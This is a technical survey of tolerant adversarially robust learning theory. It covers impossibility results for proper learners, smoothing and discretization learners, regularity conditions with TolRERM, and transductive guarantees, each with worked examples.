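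### An impossibility theorem

The theorem shows that for every radius r, dimension p and upper limit g on the tolerance, there is a class of VC dimension 1 on p-dimensional Euclidean space that no proper learner can learn for any tolerance γ between 0 and g. This holds even in the tolerantly realizable case. Since g can be 100, proper learning can fail even when the learner is compared only with hypotheses that withstand perturbations 101 times as large.

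The proof adapts the 2019 counterexample, in which each hypothesis errs at isolated spots near some of the training points. A line is enough for the construction, because every higher-dimensional space contains one. The training points x₁, …, xₙ have label 1 and lie more than 2(1+g)r apart, so even the largest balls do not overlap. Each subset Z of these points gets its own hypothesis and its own prime number q. Near every xⱼ in Z, the hypothesis gives label 0 to the points

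xⱼ + r/q, xⱼ + r/q², xⱼ + r/q³, …

and it gives label 1 everywhere else. With r = 1 and q = 2, the errors lie at distances 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on from xⱼ. With q = 3, they lie at distances 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. A power of one prime never equals a power of another, so no two hypotheses share an error. To shatter two points a and b, the class would need two hypotheses that give label 0 to a, one for each label of b. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

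If xⱼ is in Z, the errors come arbitrarily close to it, so every ball around it contains one. If xⱼ is not in Z, no ball around it of radius up to (1+g)r contains an error. The robust loss at xⱼ is therefore the same for U, for V and for any smaller ball, so a proper learner faces the same problem with tolerance as without it.

Proper learning then fails by the same argument as in 2019, with slightly different numbers. The class keeps only the hypotheses that err near exactly n/2 of the n points, and D is uniform on a random choice of n/2 points. The hypothesis that errs near the other n/2 points has R_V(h) = 0, so the problem is tolerantly realizable. After n/4 examples, each unseen point belongs to the support with probability at least 1/3, so a proper learner's average robust risk is at least 1/3.

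To make the construction work for every sample size at once, Ashtiani and colleagues place a copy for each n in its own block of the line. The step as described in their appendix has a gap, because a hypothesis from one block labels all other blocks correctly, so a proper learner could pick a hypothesis from any block that contains no data. The 2019 proof by Montasser and colleagues avoids this problem by making each hypothesis also mislabel the training points of every other block. The same change works here and keeps the VC dimension at 1.

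Ashtiani and colleagues introduced the sequences because they thought that tolerance would remove the difficulty in the original construction. It does if the isolated errors lie between the two radii, where only the reference ball reaches them. But if each error lies within distance r of its training point and the enlarged balls stay disjoint, one error per ball is enough to make the losses for U and V equal. With the sequences, the same class also remains hard for every smaller radius.

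### Why a majority vote removes the difficulty

Each hypothesis in this class errs on a countable set of points, which has volume zero, so its errors cannot affect a majority vote over a ball of positive radius. Smoothing therefore turns every hypothesis in the class into the constant classifier 1, which has no robust error, and a learner that smooths can start from any of them. The constant classifier is not in the class, because every hypothesis errs near half of the training points in its own block. A proper learner therefore has to find a hypothesis whose errors lie away from the support of D, and the sample does not contain enough information for this.

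Errors with positive volume can still make the vote wrong. But if the errors of different hypotheses never overlap, as in the counterexample, at most 2(1+1/γ)^p hypotheses can produce a wrong vote within the same U(x). This is because a hypothesis produces a wrong vote at z only if it errs on at least half of the small ball W(z) of radius γr, and W(z) fills a fraction (1+1/γ)^(−p) of V(x).

Shattering n training points requires 2^(n−1) hypotheses that err near x₁. After smoothing, the loss class of such a construction can therefore shatter at most 2 + p · log₂(1+1/γ) points. For γ = 0.1, the limit is 5 points in one dimension and 36 in ten dimensions. There was no limit before smoothing.

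### RERM-and-Smooth

For the tolerantly realizable case, Ashtiani and colleagues propose a learner with two steps:

1. Run RERM for the enlarged balls V on the training sample. Call its output ĥ.
2. At each input z, return the majority of the labels that ĥ gives in W(z).

The proof compares each enlarged ball V(x) with a finite set of points. Let η = (1/3) · (1+1/γ)^(−p), the same quantity as β in the analysis of perturb-and-smooth. A finite subset C(x) of V(x) is an η-net if every hypothesis in H that gives some label to at least a fraction η of V(x) also gives that label to a point of C(x). A hypothesis in H that mislabels at least a fraction η of V(x) therefore mislabels some point of C(x), but one that mislabels a smaller fraction may label all of C(x) correctly.

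For thresholds with r = 1 and γ = 0.1, V(x) has length 2.2 and η is 1/33, so a large error has length at least 0.067. A threshold errs on a stretch that starts at one end of V(x), so the two points x − 1.04 and x + 1.04 form an η-net. For a general class, standard VC theory shows that a random sample of order d/η points, up to a logarithmic factor, is likely to be an η-net.

The guarantee then follows in four steps:

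1. Suppose the smoothed classifier errs at some z in U(x). Then ĥ errs on at least half of W(z). Since W(z) fills a fraction 3η of V(x), ĥ errs on at least 1.5η of V(x) and hence at some point of C(x). The robust loss of the smoothed classifier for U is therefore never larger than the robust loss of ĥ for C.
2. Each C(x) has at most k points, with k of order d/η. By the lemma for finitely many perturbations, the loss class for C has VC dimension of order d log k, and uniform convergence holds.
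3. RERM finds a hypothesis with no error on the enlarged balls of the training examples, so it has no error on their nets either. With enough examples, the robust risk of ĥ for C is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. By step 1, the robust risk of the smoothed classifier for U is also at most ε.

Up to further logarithmic factors, the sample size is of order

(d · (log d + p · log(1+1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε.

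The nets appear only in the proof, so the learner never has to construct them. For p = 10, γ = 0.1 and d = 10, d/η is about 8 × 10¹¹, so a learner could hardly store a net for each training example. The sample size depends on this number only through its logarithm, which is about 27. The corresponding factor in the compression bound is 24.

Unlike perturb-and-smooth, RERM accounts for the entire ball around each training example, so it needs additional examples only to generalize from these balls to those around new inputs.

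A variation of the counterexample shows that the factor p · log(1+1/γ) is not just an artifact of the proof. It replaces the isolated errors with disjoint balls of radius γr whose centres lie in U(xⱼ). For γ < 1/2, at least (1/(2γ))^p of these balls fit around each training point, which is enough for about n = p · log₂(1/(2γ)) training points. The vote removes none of these errors, so RERM-and-Smooth fails in the same way as a proper learner. After n/4 examples, its average robust risk is still at least 1/3. For images with 784 pixels and γ = 0.1, n is 1,820, so 455 examples are not enough even though the VC dimension is 1.

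In the agnostic case, Ashtiani and colleagues choose ĥ by its loss on the nets, so this version of the learner must be given the nets. The original learner also works. Let h* be a hypothesis with nearly the smallest R_V(h). On the sample, the average loss of ĥ for C is at most its average loss for V, which is at most the average loss of h* for V. By uniform convergence, the risk of ĥ for C is close to its average loss on the sample. The average loss of h* is close to R_V(h*) because h* does not depend on the sample. The smoothed classifier therefore has robust risk at most R_V(h*) + ε, and 1/ε² replaces 1/ε in the sample size.

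### RERM-and-Discretize

Ashtiani and colleagues handle the agnostic case more directly by replacing the vote with rounding. They fix a set of points, such as a grid, so that every input lies within γr of at least one of them. C(x) now consists of the grid points in V(x). The learner runs RERM for these finite sets to obtain ĥ, then gives each input z the label that ĥ assigns to the nearest grid point c(z).

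On a line with r = 1 and γ = 0.1, a grid with spacing 0.2 is fine enough. Take the input x = 5.05. The adversary can reach every point from 4.05 to 6.05, and V(x) runs from 3.95 to 6.15, so C(x) consists of the 11 grid points 4.0, 4.2, …, 6.0. Suppose the adversary moves x to z = 4.05. The nearest grid point is 4.0, which is outside U(x) but inside V(x). The triangle inequality guarantees this for every z in U(x):

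dist(x, c(z)) ≤ dist(x, z) + dist(z, c(z)) ≤ r + γr = (1+γ)r.

Every label that the rounded classifier gives within U(x) therefore comes from a point of C(x). If ĥ is correct at these 11 points, the rounded classifier is correct on all of U(x). Its robust loss for U is therefore at most the loss of ĥ for C, which is at most the loss of ĥ for V.

The agnostic guarantee follows because RERM for C comes within ε of the best risk for C in H, and that best risk is never larger than the best risk for V. If each V(x) contains at most k grid points, the learner needs on the order of (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, or (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε in the tolerantly realizable case, up to logarithmic factors.

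In p-dimensional Euclidean space, a grid with spacing 2γr/√p is fine enough. Ashtiani and colleagues bound log k by order p · (log(1+1/γ) + log p), which gives

(d · p · (log(1+1/γ) + log p) + log(1/δ))/ε²

in the agnostic case and the same expression with 1/ε in the realizable case. Compared with RERM-and-Smooth, log d disappears and a term with log p takes its place. The new term comes from counting the grid points in a cube around the ball. A comparison of volumes shows that the ball itself contains at most (2.07 · (2+1/γ))^p grid points, so log p is unnecessary.

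The covering argument for tolerant learnability also used this rounding, but it counts the N balls that cover the entire input space. In 2025, Montasser and colleagues also used such a cover to turn an online learner into a tolerant compression scheme that stores d · log(eN/d) examples. RERM-and-Discretize counts only the grid points near a single input, so its sample size does not depend on the size of the space.

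### What "almost proper" means

Ashtiani and colleagues call their learner "almost proper" because its output is "similar" to a hypothesis in H. They say that RERM-and-Discretize moves the decision boundary slightly to follow the edges of the grid cells. For example, a threshold at 5.13 labels the grid point 5.0 as 0 and the grid point 5.2 as 1. Rounding moves the threshold to 5.1, halfway between them, and the result is still a threshold.

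Each learner's output agrees with ĥ at every z where ĥ gives all of W(z) the same label, so it can differ from ĥ only within distance γr of a point where ĥ changes its label. This is informative if ĥ has a simple boundary, but if ĥ switches labels everywhere on a scale finer than γr, the output can differ from it anywhere.

Classifiers that differ little in this sense can still differ greatly in robustness. In the impossibility theorem's class, ĥ and its smoothed version differ only on a set of volume zero, but with too few examples the average robust risk is at least 1/3 for ĥ and zero for the smoothed version. Rounding can also enlarge an error at a single grid point to the whole surrounding cell, although it removes isolated errors between grid points. An "almost proper" learner's output may therefore have no nearby hypothesis in H with almost the same robust risk, and a user who needs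 a member of H cannot simply omit the last step.

The practical advantage is that the output depends on only one hypothesis from H and a fixed rule for reading its labels. The 2026 majority votes combine on the order of d′ hypotheses, up to a term for the confidence level, and d′ can be as large as 2,047 when d = 10.

### The cost of training and prediction

In 2023, Ashtiani and colleagues called smoothing at prediction time "potentially expensive". A vote over 83 random points can replace the exact vote here, as it can in perturb-and-smooth, because a ĥ that is correct on the net C(x) errs on less than a third of any W(z). The classifier should draw new points for each prediction, since an adversary who knows the points could search U(x) for an input at which they give the wrong majority. RERM-and-Discretize avoids this problem because it only rounds each coordinate and evaluates ĥ once.

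Training depends on an RERM oracle, a subroutine that solves the RERM problem exactly for any sample. The theory counts calls to this oracle but not the time each call takes. Even evaluating the robust loss of one hypothesis on one example requires deciding whether the hypothesis errs anywhere in a ball. The grid makes this task finite, but for p = 10 and γ = 0.1 each ball contains about 6 × 10¹² grid points.

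For neural networks, adversarial training replaces the oracle. It may miss a harmful perturbation or return a hypothesis that does not minimize the loss, and the guarantees do not cover either failure.

Tolerance reduces the number of oracle calls compared with the learners of 2026. Without tolerance, some classes and perturbation sets require at least d′ calls, by Montasser's lower bound. One call is enough for every class of finite VC dimension when tolerance is allowed in Euclidean space.

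### Tolerance and smoothed adversaries

Ashtiani and colleagues draw their link between tolerance and smoothed analysis from online learning, where finite VC dimension is enough once random noise disturbs the adversary's choices. In robust learning, the noise replaces the adversary's point z with a uniformly random point of W(z). They describe learning against this smoothed adversary as "exactly the problem of tolerantly robust learning".

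To test this claim, define the smoothed loss of h at (x, y) as the highest probability of error that the adversary can achieve by choosing z. Let r = 1 and γ = 0.1, and consider the input x = 0 with label 0 and the threshold at 1.05. The robust loss is 0 for U, because the adversary only reaches 1, and it is 1 for V, which extends to 1.1. The smoothed adversary's best choice is z = 1. The random point then lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and exceeds 1.05 with probability 0.25, which is the smoothed loss.

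The impossibility theorem shows that the tolerant and smoothed problems differ. In the class it uses, each hypothesis errs only on a set of volume zero, so a random point falls in that set with probability zero. Every hypothesis therefore has smoothed loss zero at every training point, and a proper learner for the smoothed problem needs no examples. The same class has no proper learner for the tolerant problem.

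Two weaker relations hold. The smoothed risk of h, its expected smoothed loss over D, is at most R_V(h), because the random point always lies in V(x). If the majority vote of h is wrong at z, then h is wrong at a random point of W(z) with probability at least 1/2. The smoothed classifier's robust risk for U is therefore at most twice the smoothed risk of h.

In the tolerantly realizable case, a learner that achieves smoothed risk ε/2 and then takes a majority vote thus solves the tolerant problem. In the agnostic case, the factor of 2 remains, so if the best smoothed risk in H is 1%, this argument guarantees only a risk of about 2%. Conversely, a tolerant learner may not solve the smoothed problem, because its guarantee covers only U(x) and the random shift can move the adversary's point outside U(x).

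### Unlabelled data and later results

Ashtiani and colleagues also give a semi-supervised learner, which runs RERM on the possible labellings of a large unlabelled sample, uses a smaller labelled sample to choose among the results, and then rounds to a grid. In the realizable case, the number of labelled examples it needs depends mainly on the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way while keeping the label constant on each input's enlarged ball. This number is at most d. In the agnostic case, the learner only guarantees a risk of at most three times the best robust risk, plus ε.

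They left open whether the dependence on p can disappear when γ = 1, where the reference ball has twice the adversary's radius. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had achieved this in 2021 for transductive learning, in which the learner receives the test inputs before predicting their labels. The dimension-free bounds of 2026 remove the dependence on p from the sample size, but they rely on large votes.

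RERM-and-Smooth cannot achieve such a bound. In high dimensions, two balls of radius r whose centres are r apart overlap in only a tiny fraction of their volume, so the counterexample with error balls still works for γ = 1 after removing the overlaps. At least 1.1^p error sets fit around each training point, so the required number of examples grows linearly with p. Another learner that calls RERM only once might avoid this dependence.

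The later results on proper learning impose conditions on H. Hanneke and Shaeiri give a proper learner for classes with a finite projection number k. It needs no tolerance, and order (k · d · log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice in the realizable case. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* shows that, with tolerance, a variant of RERM can rely on a geometric condition on the decision boundaries instead of a finite projection number.

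## Classes with smooth boundaries, where proper tolerant learning works

In the class that rules out proper tolerant learning in general, each hypothesis errs at isolated points clustered around the training inputs. Few practical classifiers behave like this. Proper learning is possible when a smoothness condition is combined with tolerance, and the learner is a small variation of RERM. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins, Kumar, Yu and Chaudhuri, in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, proved that smooth boundaries are not enough on their own, because even linear classifiers can fail.

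### Linear classifiers can fail too

A linear classifier gives x the label 1 if w·x ≥ b and 0 otherwise, where w is a unit vector. Its boundary lies at distance |b| from the origin. Let H_W be the class of linear classifiers with |b| ≤ W.

If the perturbation sets are balls of radius r, this class is easy to learn because the robust loss only shifts the boundary by r, in a direction that depends on the label. The same is true of thresholds. In p dimensions, the loss class therefore has VC dimension at most 2(p+1), and RERM works without tolerance.

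Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that for other, contrived perturbation sets, no proper learner can robustly learn H_W. Their construction uses a sphere around the origin, but a circle of radius W in the plane shows the idea. Every classifier in H_W gives label 1 to the point Ww on the circle, because w·(Ww) = W ≥ b. If b = W, the boundary touches the circle only at this point, and the rest of the circle and its interior get label 0.

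Place three training points x₁, x₂ and x₃ with label 0 near the centre, and cut the circle into three arcs. Let U(xᵢ) consist of xᵢ and the i-th arc. Every classifier in H_W makes a robust error on at least one of the three points, and a classifier that touches the circle inside the i-th arc errs only on xᵢ. The rest of the argument is the same as in the 2019 counterexample. If D is uniform on two of the points, a proper learner that has seen only one of them has an average robust risk of at least 1/4.

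The extension to larger samples also follows the 2019 proof. For samples of size m, a block of 3m training points needs one arc for each choice of m of them, and that arc lies in the perturbation sets of those m points. Since arcs can be arbitrarily short, the circle has room for a block for every m. Each perturbation set also contains all arcs of the other blocks, so a learner gains nothing by touching the circle there. For every sample size, the proper learner therefore fails on some block.

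The limit W matters because a linear classifier with b > W labels the whole circle 0 and makes no robust error. A majority vote over three classifiers that touch the circle at different points does the same. No classifier in H_W can match such a vote, however many classifiers vote, so the projection number of H_W is infinite. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proper learner requires a finite projection number, so it does not apply to this class.

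### Tolerance for arbitrary sets

Arcs have no radius, so tolerance has to be an added distance here. Let U_t(x) be the set of all points within distance t of U(x). The reference set is V(x) = U_τ(x) for some τ > 0. For balls of radius r, τ equals γr. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write γ for the added distance itself, and they assume that every U(x) has diameter at most D.

Tolerance limits the circle construction. Let W = 1 and τ = 0.1. A classifier that touches the circle at some point is correct on all of V(x) only if U(x) contains no part of the circle within about 26° of that point. Very short arcs therefore no longer allow different classifiers to be robust to different reference sets, so the construction does not work for every m.

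### Regular classes

The geometric condition is called regularity. A classifier h is regular at radius α if every input lies in some ball of radius α on which h gives a single label. The ball need not be centred at the input. A class is regular if all its hypotheses are regular at the same α.

Linear classifiers are regular at every radius, because a ball of any size fits on either side of the boundary and can touch it at any point. A classifier that gives label 1 to a disc of radius 2 and label 0 elsewhere is regular for α up to 2. For larger α, no ball of radius α fits inside the disc.

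A classifier that gives label 1 to the quadrant where both coordinates are at least 0 is not regular at any radius. For α = 1, regularity fails at the input (0.1, 0.1). Every ball of radius 1 inside the quadrant has a centre with both coordinates at least 1. That centre is at least 1.27 away from the input, so the ball does not contain it. For a smaller α, regularity fails at an input closer to the corner. The isolated errors in the earlier counterexamples also violate regularity at every radius.

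Bhattacharjee and colleagues connect regularity to the reach of the decision boundary, a standard measure of smoothness in geometry. The reach is the largest r such that every point less than r from the boundary has a unique nearest boundary point. A circle of radius 2 has reach 2, since its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. A boundary with a corner has reach zero, because points on the corner's bisector have two nearest boundary points however close they are to the corner.

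If the boundary between the two labels has reach greater than α, the classifier is regular at α. An input at distance α or more from the boundary can be the centre of its own ball. For a closer input, the centre lies on the ray from the nearest boundary point through the input, at distance α from that point. Because the reach exceeds α, no other boundary point is closer to the centre, so the ball of radius α around it contains the input and does not cross the boundary.

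Regularity is restrictive because it rules out boundaries with corners. ReLU activations are piecewise linear, so the boundary of a neural network that uses them consists of flat pieces that usually meet at corners. Ashtiani and colleagues note that several other works use the same property under different names. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) adapts it by defining "nice" perturbation sets instead of regular hypotheses.

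### TolRERM

The learner of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, TolRERM, has two steps:

1. Draw an enlargement t uniformly at random between 0 and τ.
2. Run RERM for the sets U_t on the training sample, and output the result ĥ.

TolRERM is proper because it outputs ĥ without smoothing or rounding, and it calls RERM only once.

The proof replaces each infinite set U_t(x) with a finite cover. For a small distance s, let C(x) be a finite subset of U_t(x) such that every point of U_t(x) lies within s of some point of C(x). Suppose h is regular at radius s and errs at some z in U_{t−s}(x). By regularity, z lies in a ball of radius s on which h errs everywhere. The centre of this ball is within s of z, so it belongs to U_t(x), and some point of C(x) is within s of it. That point lies in the ball, so h errs there too.

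A hypothesis that errs anywhere in U_{t−s}(x) therefore errs somewhere in C(x). This step would fail if errors could be isolated. Since C(x) is part of U_t(x), the loss for C lies between the losses for U_{t−s} and U_t. Later work calls this kind of convergence argument "sandwich uniform convergence". Comparing volumes shows that C(x) needs at most k = (1 + 2(D+τ)/s)^p points, so by the lemma for finitely many perturbations, the loss class for C has VC dimension of order d log k.

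Choosing the enlargement t at random limits how often the losses for C and U_t differ. For a fixed hypothesis and example, the robust loss switches from 0 to 1 at a single enlargement, where the growing set first reaches an error. The losses for C and U_t can differ only if this switch happens between t − s and t. If t were fixed in advance, there could be a distribution D for which the switch falls in this interval for every example. When t is uniformly random, the switch falls in the interval with probability at most s/τ.

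The proof uses s = εδτ/14, so the expected fraction of the sample with its switch in the critical interval is at most εδ/14. By Markov's inequality, the actual fraction exceeds ε/7 with probability at most δ/2.

Let h* be a hypothesis with the smallest R_V(h), and write R̂ for an average loss on the sample. In outline, the guarantee follows in five steps:

1. Unless t < s, which has probability εδ/14, U(x) lies inside U_{t−s}(x), so R_U(ĥ) ≤ R_C(ĥ).
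2. By uniform convergence for the finite sets, R_C(ĥ) ≤ R̂_C(ĥ) + ε/7.
3. C(x) is part of U_t(x), and ĥ minimizes the average loss for U_t, so R̂_C(ĥ) ≤ R̂_t(ĥ) ≤ R̂_t(h*).
4. Because t is random, R̂_t(h*) ≤ R̂_C(h*) + ε/7.
5. By uniform convergence again, R̂_C(h*) ≤ R_C(h*) + ε/7, and R_C(h*) ≤ R_V(h*) because C(x) lies inside V(x).

Together, these steps bound R_U(ĥ) by R_V(h*) + 3ε/7. Up to further logarithmic factors, Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtain a sample size of order

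d · p · log(D/(τδ)) / ε²

in the agnostic case. An earlier version of *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, from a 2022 workshop, writes the logarithm as log(pD/(ετδ)), which shows some of the hidden factors. For balls, D/τ is 2/γ, so the result is close to the bound for the improper compression learner, which has p · log(1+1/γ) in the same place.

### A fixed enlargement is enough

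The proof can avoid the random enlargement by comparing ĥ directly with the average loss of h* for V, as in the agnostic argument for RERM-and-Smooth. Steps 4 and 5 are then unnecessary, and the learner can run RERM for V.

This also allows a much coarser cover. Let β be the smaller of α and τ. The cover now only has to detect errors inside U(x), so it can consist of points in U_β(x) with spacing β. It has at most (3 + 2D/β)^p points, which gives a sample size of order

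(d · p · log(3 + 2D/β) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

up to logarithmic factors, with 1/ε in place of 1/ε² in the tolerantly realizable case. Neither ε nor δ appears inside the logarithm with D.

For p = 10, D = 20, τ = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the random version needs a spacing of about 0.00018, and ln k is about 124. With the fixed enlargement and α ≥ 1, ln k is about 38. The difference is modest because the cover's size enters only through its logarithm.

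### When the boundary is less smooth

The covering lemma of Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumes that H is regular at radius τ, the scale of the tolerance. A class may be regular only at some smaller radius α, for instance if it contains discs of radius 0.01 and τ is 1. The lemma as stated does not apply to such a class, but its proof uses only balls of radius εδτ/14. A class that is regular at one radius is also regular at every smaller radius, so the proof works unchanged for any α ≥ εδτ/14.

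For a still smaller α, the spacing of the cover must shrink to α, and log(D/α) replaces log(D/τ). With the fixed enlargement, this already happens once α falls below τ. In the example above, reducing α from 1 to 0.01 raises ln k from 38 to 83. Less smooth boundaries therefore require more examples, but the number grows slowly as α shrinks. The bound is infinite at α = 0, as it must be, because the class with isolated errors has no proper tolerant learner.

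### Counting the error balls

The 2019 counterexample shows where the factor p · log(r/α) comes from. In that construction, shattering n training points requires 2^(n−1) separate error spots near each of them, one for every hypothesis that errs there. The spots are single points, so any number of them fit. Under regularity at radius α, each spot must contain a ball of radius α, which limits how many fit.

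Suppose the spots are exactly such balls, disjoint and inside a ball of radius r. Each fills a fraction (α/r)^p of the volume, so

2^(n−1) · (α/r)^p ≤ 1, that is, n ≤ 1 + p · log₂(r/α).

For α = r/10, the limit is 4 training points on a line, 7 in the plane and 34 in ten dimensions. On a line, an interval of length 2 has room for ten intervals of length 0.2, which is enough for the 8 spots required for 4 points but not the 16 required for 5.

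A proper learner cannot avoid this factor, for the same reason that RERM-and-Smooth cannot avoid its dependence on p. At least ((r−α)/(2α))^p disjoint balls of radius α fit into a ball of radius r. For α = r/10, this gives at least 4.5^p balls, which is enough for about 2.2p training points. If these points are far apart, the resulting class is regular at α and still has VC dimension 1, but a proper learner needs a number of examples that grows linearly with p.

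With regularity, proper learning needs only finitely many samples, but the number still depends on the dimension. Montasser's bagging learner avoids this dependence because its majority vote doesn't have to belong to the class.

### Corners and other irregular boundaries

The argument with a fixed enlargement requires less than regularity. It is enough that the ball's centre lies within τ of the error z and that h gives the whole ball the same label as z. The ball does not have to contain z.

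The quadrant satisfies this weaker condition. If z lies in the quadrant, so does the ball of radius 0.7τ around z + (0.7τ, 0.7τ), whose centre is about 0.99τ from z. A cover of V(x) with spacing 0.7τ therefore detects every error in U(x), including one at the corner. With tolerance, corners are mostly harmless, although sharper ones require a finer cover. Thin spikes and small isolated regions remain a problem because there may be no large enough ball nearby.

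Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend TolRERM to classes that are not regular. Their proof covers U(x) with balls instead of single points and uses the robust VC dimension for balls, which is the VC dimension v of the loss class when the perturbation sets are balls.

When the enlargement is fixed, U(x) can be covered by k balls of radius τ centered at points of U(x), where k is at most (1 + 2D/τ)^p. These balls all lie inside V(x), and h errs on their union exactly when it errs on at least one of them. The count for finitely many perturbations therefore applies with balls in place of points, so the loss class for the unions has VC dimension of order v · log k. The sample size has the same form as before, with v in place of d.

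This result is useful when H behaves well for balls but the real perturbation sets are more complicated. For H_W, v is at most 2(p+1), so the result also implies that tolerance restores proper learning for linear classifiers on the circle. For quadrants in the plane, v is finite because a few polynomial inequalities describe the inputs within distance τ of a quadrant. For the class from the impossibility theorem, v is infinite because the errors come arbitrarily close to the training points.

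### Learners that see only random perturbations

All these guarantees assume that RERM can account for every point of an enlarged set. A learner with weaker access can only request random points from the perturbation sets, as perturb-and-smooth does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a proper learner with only this access may need on the order of (D/τ)^p sampling queries.

A small example shows why. Let D always return the point x with label 0. Let U(x) be the ball of radius R centred at x, plus one extra point at distance R + 2τ from x, either on the far left or the far right. The learner must choose between two linear classifiers. One gives label 1 only to a region on the left that contains the possible extra point there, and the other does the same on the right. The correct choice is the classifier whose label-1 region is on the side without the extra point.

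In V(x), the extra point becomes a small ball of radius τ, and the main ball has radius R + τ. A random point of V(x) rarely falls into the small ball, as in the example that defeats perturb-and-smooth. The probability is at most (1 + R/τ)^(−p). The learner has to guess until it finds the small ball.

In the lower-bound proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the learner also has to choose between two fixed linear classifiers. An improper learner could succeed in the same example without any queries by outputting the constant classifier 0. The bound therefore does not show that every learner with random access needs exponentially many queries.

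### Limiting the probability near the boundary

Regularity restricts the shape of every boundary but requires no assumption about the distribution. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) instead assume that inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and limit only how much probability lies near the boundary. A classifier has boundary profile K if, for every r > 0, an input lies within distance r of the boundary with probability at most Kr.

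This condition allows corners. An intersection of m half-spaces has a profile of order √(log m), and even an isolated error is harmless because a Gaussian input is rarely close to it. For fixed K and ε, the learner of Lange and colleagues runs in time polynomial in the input dimension, whereas the analysis of TolRERM does not count the running time of RERM calls.

Their learner is improper, however. It fits a polynomial while limiting how much the polynomial's value can change near an input, then applies a random threshold to get a classifier. With suitable settings, its robust risk exceeds the lowest ordinary error among classifiers of profile K by at most a constant times Kr. At a fixed radius r, this excess does not shrink to zero with more examples, whereas TolRERM can come within any ε of its benchmark.

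## Tolerance without a distance: competing with perturbations applied twice

The tolerant guarantees so far need a distance, either to enlarge a radius or to add a margin around U(x). The definition of tolerant learning does not need one, and in 2023 Ashtiani and colleagues stated it for any two families of sets with U(x) inside V(x) before turning to balls. But without a distance, a user still needs some rule for choosing V(x). Two papers from 2021 and 2022 use a rule that depends only on U.

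### Inputs that share a perturbation

For any point z, let U⁻¹(z) be the set of inputs that the adversary can turn into z. The set U⁻¹(U)(x) is the union of U⁻¹(z) over all z in U(x), so it contains every point that shares at least one possible perturbation with x. In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues defined V(x) as the union of smoothing sets W(z) over all z in U(x). Choosing W = U⁻¹ gives U⁻¹(U).

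Suppose U(x) is the closed ball of radius r around x, in Euclidean space of any dimension. Two such balls share a point exactly when their centres are at most 2r apart, so U⁻¹(U)(x) is the closed ball of radius 2r around x. This corresponds to a tolerance of γ = 1.

In other metric spaces the set can be smaller than the ball of radius 2r. On the integers with r = 1.5, the adversary can move 0 only to −1, 0 or 1, and 3 only to 2, 3 or 4. The two inputs share no perturbation, although they are exactly 2r apart.

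If perturbations work in only one direction, U⁻¹(U) differs from applying U twice. Suppose the adversary can raise a number by up to 1 but not lower it, so U(5) is the interval from 5 to 6. The input 4 belongs to U⁻¹(U)(5) because the adversary can turn both 4 and 5 into 5. The full set U⁻¹(U)(5) runs from 4 to 6, whereas applying U twice to 5 gives the interval from 5 to 7. If the label at x = 5 is 1, a classifier that predicts 1 only above 4.5 is correct on all of U(5) but wrong on part of the reference set U⁻¹(U)(5), such as at 4.

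### Labelling a batch of test points

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, used this reference set for transductive learning, where the learner receives a batch of test points before it labels any of them. The training and test sets each contain n examples drawn from D. The adversary knows the learner, the data and the true labels, and replaces each test input x with a point of U(x). It may also perturb the training inputs, but not their labels. The learner receives the perturbed points and must label the test batch.

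In the realizable case, where some hypothesis in H has zero robust risk for U⁻¹(U), the learner looks for any h in H that passes two tests:

1. For each training point z with label y, h gives label y to all of U⁻¹(z).
2. For each test point z, h gives a single label to all of U⁻¹(z), whether 0 or 1.

It then labels each test point z with h(z). For balls, the tests involve only the ball of radius r around each point the learner receives.

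The proof relies on the original input x always lying in U⁻¹(z), even though the learner never sees x. Since h is constant on U⁻¹(z), it gives x and z the same label. It therefore makes no error on the original training inputs, and it errs on a perturbed test point only if it also errs on the original one. The adversary has dropped out of the problem, and a standard count is enough:

1. The 2n original inputs are independent draws, so every division into a training half and a test half is equally likely. If a fixed labelling makes at least εn errors on the 2n inputs, all of them fall into the test half with probability at most 2^(−εn).
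2. By Sauer's lemma, H can label the 2n inputs in at most (2n)^d ways, for d ≥ 2. The probability that any of these labellings fits the training half but errs on more than εn test inputs is at most (2n)^d · 2^(−εn).

Setting this probability equal to δ gives an error on the perturbed test batch of at most

(d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

The bound contains neither the dimension p nor the radius, and it holds for every U. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 3,000, the learner mislabels at most 4.3% of the batch, whether the images have 784 pixels or a million. By contrast, the 2023 compression bound at γ = 1 multiplies d/ε by 543 for 784-pixel images.

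Montasser and colleagues also replace d with a quantity that is never larger, because only hypotheses that pass the tests matter. For example, let H contain all functions on the segment from 0 to 10, and let r = 1. H has infinite VC dimension. But if h gives neighbouring inputs alternating labels and is constant on the ball around each perturbed point, the perturbed points must be more than 2 apart. At most five such points fit on the segment, and the quantity that replaces d is 5.

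### Where the proof needs the larger set

The larger set U⁻¹(U) matters only for showing that some hypothesis passes the tests, and the counting argument does not use it. Let r = 1, and let the test input be 0 with label 0. The threshold at 1.5 is correct on all of U(0), which runs from −1 to 1. But if the adversary moves the input to 1, the second test covers the interval from 0 to 2, where this threshold gives both labels, so the learner would reject it even though it is perfectly robust for U.

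A hypothesis that is correct on all of U⁻¹(U)(x) passes whichever z the adversary chooses, because U⁻¹(z) always lies inside that set. Here, any threshold above 2 passes. According to Montasser and colleagues, for some classes of VC dimension 1 and some distributions, the best robust risk is 0 for U but 1 for U⁻¹(U), the largest possible gap between the two benchmarks, and their learner fails in these cases.

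In the agnostic case, the learner minimizes the larger of two fractions, the share of training points that fail the first test and the share of test points that fail the second. Let OPT be the best robust risk in H for U⁻¹(U). The error on the batch is then at most

2 · OPT + O(√((d + log(1/δ))/n)).

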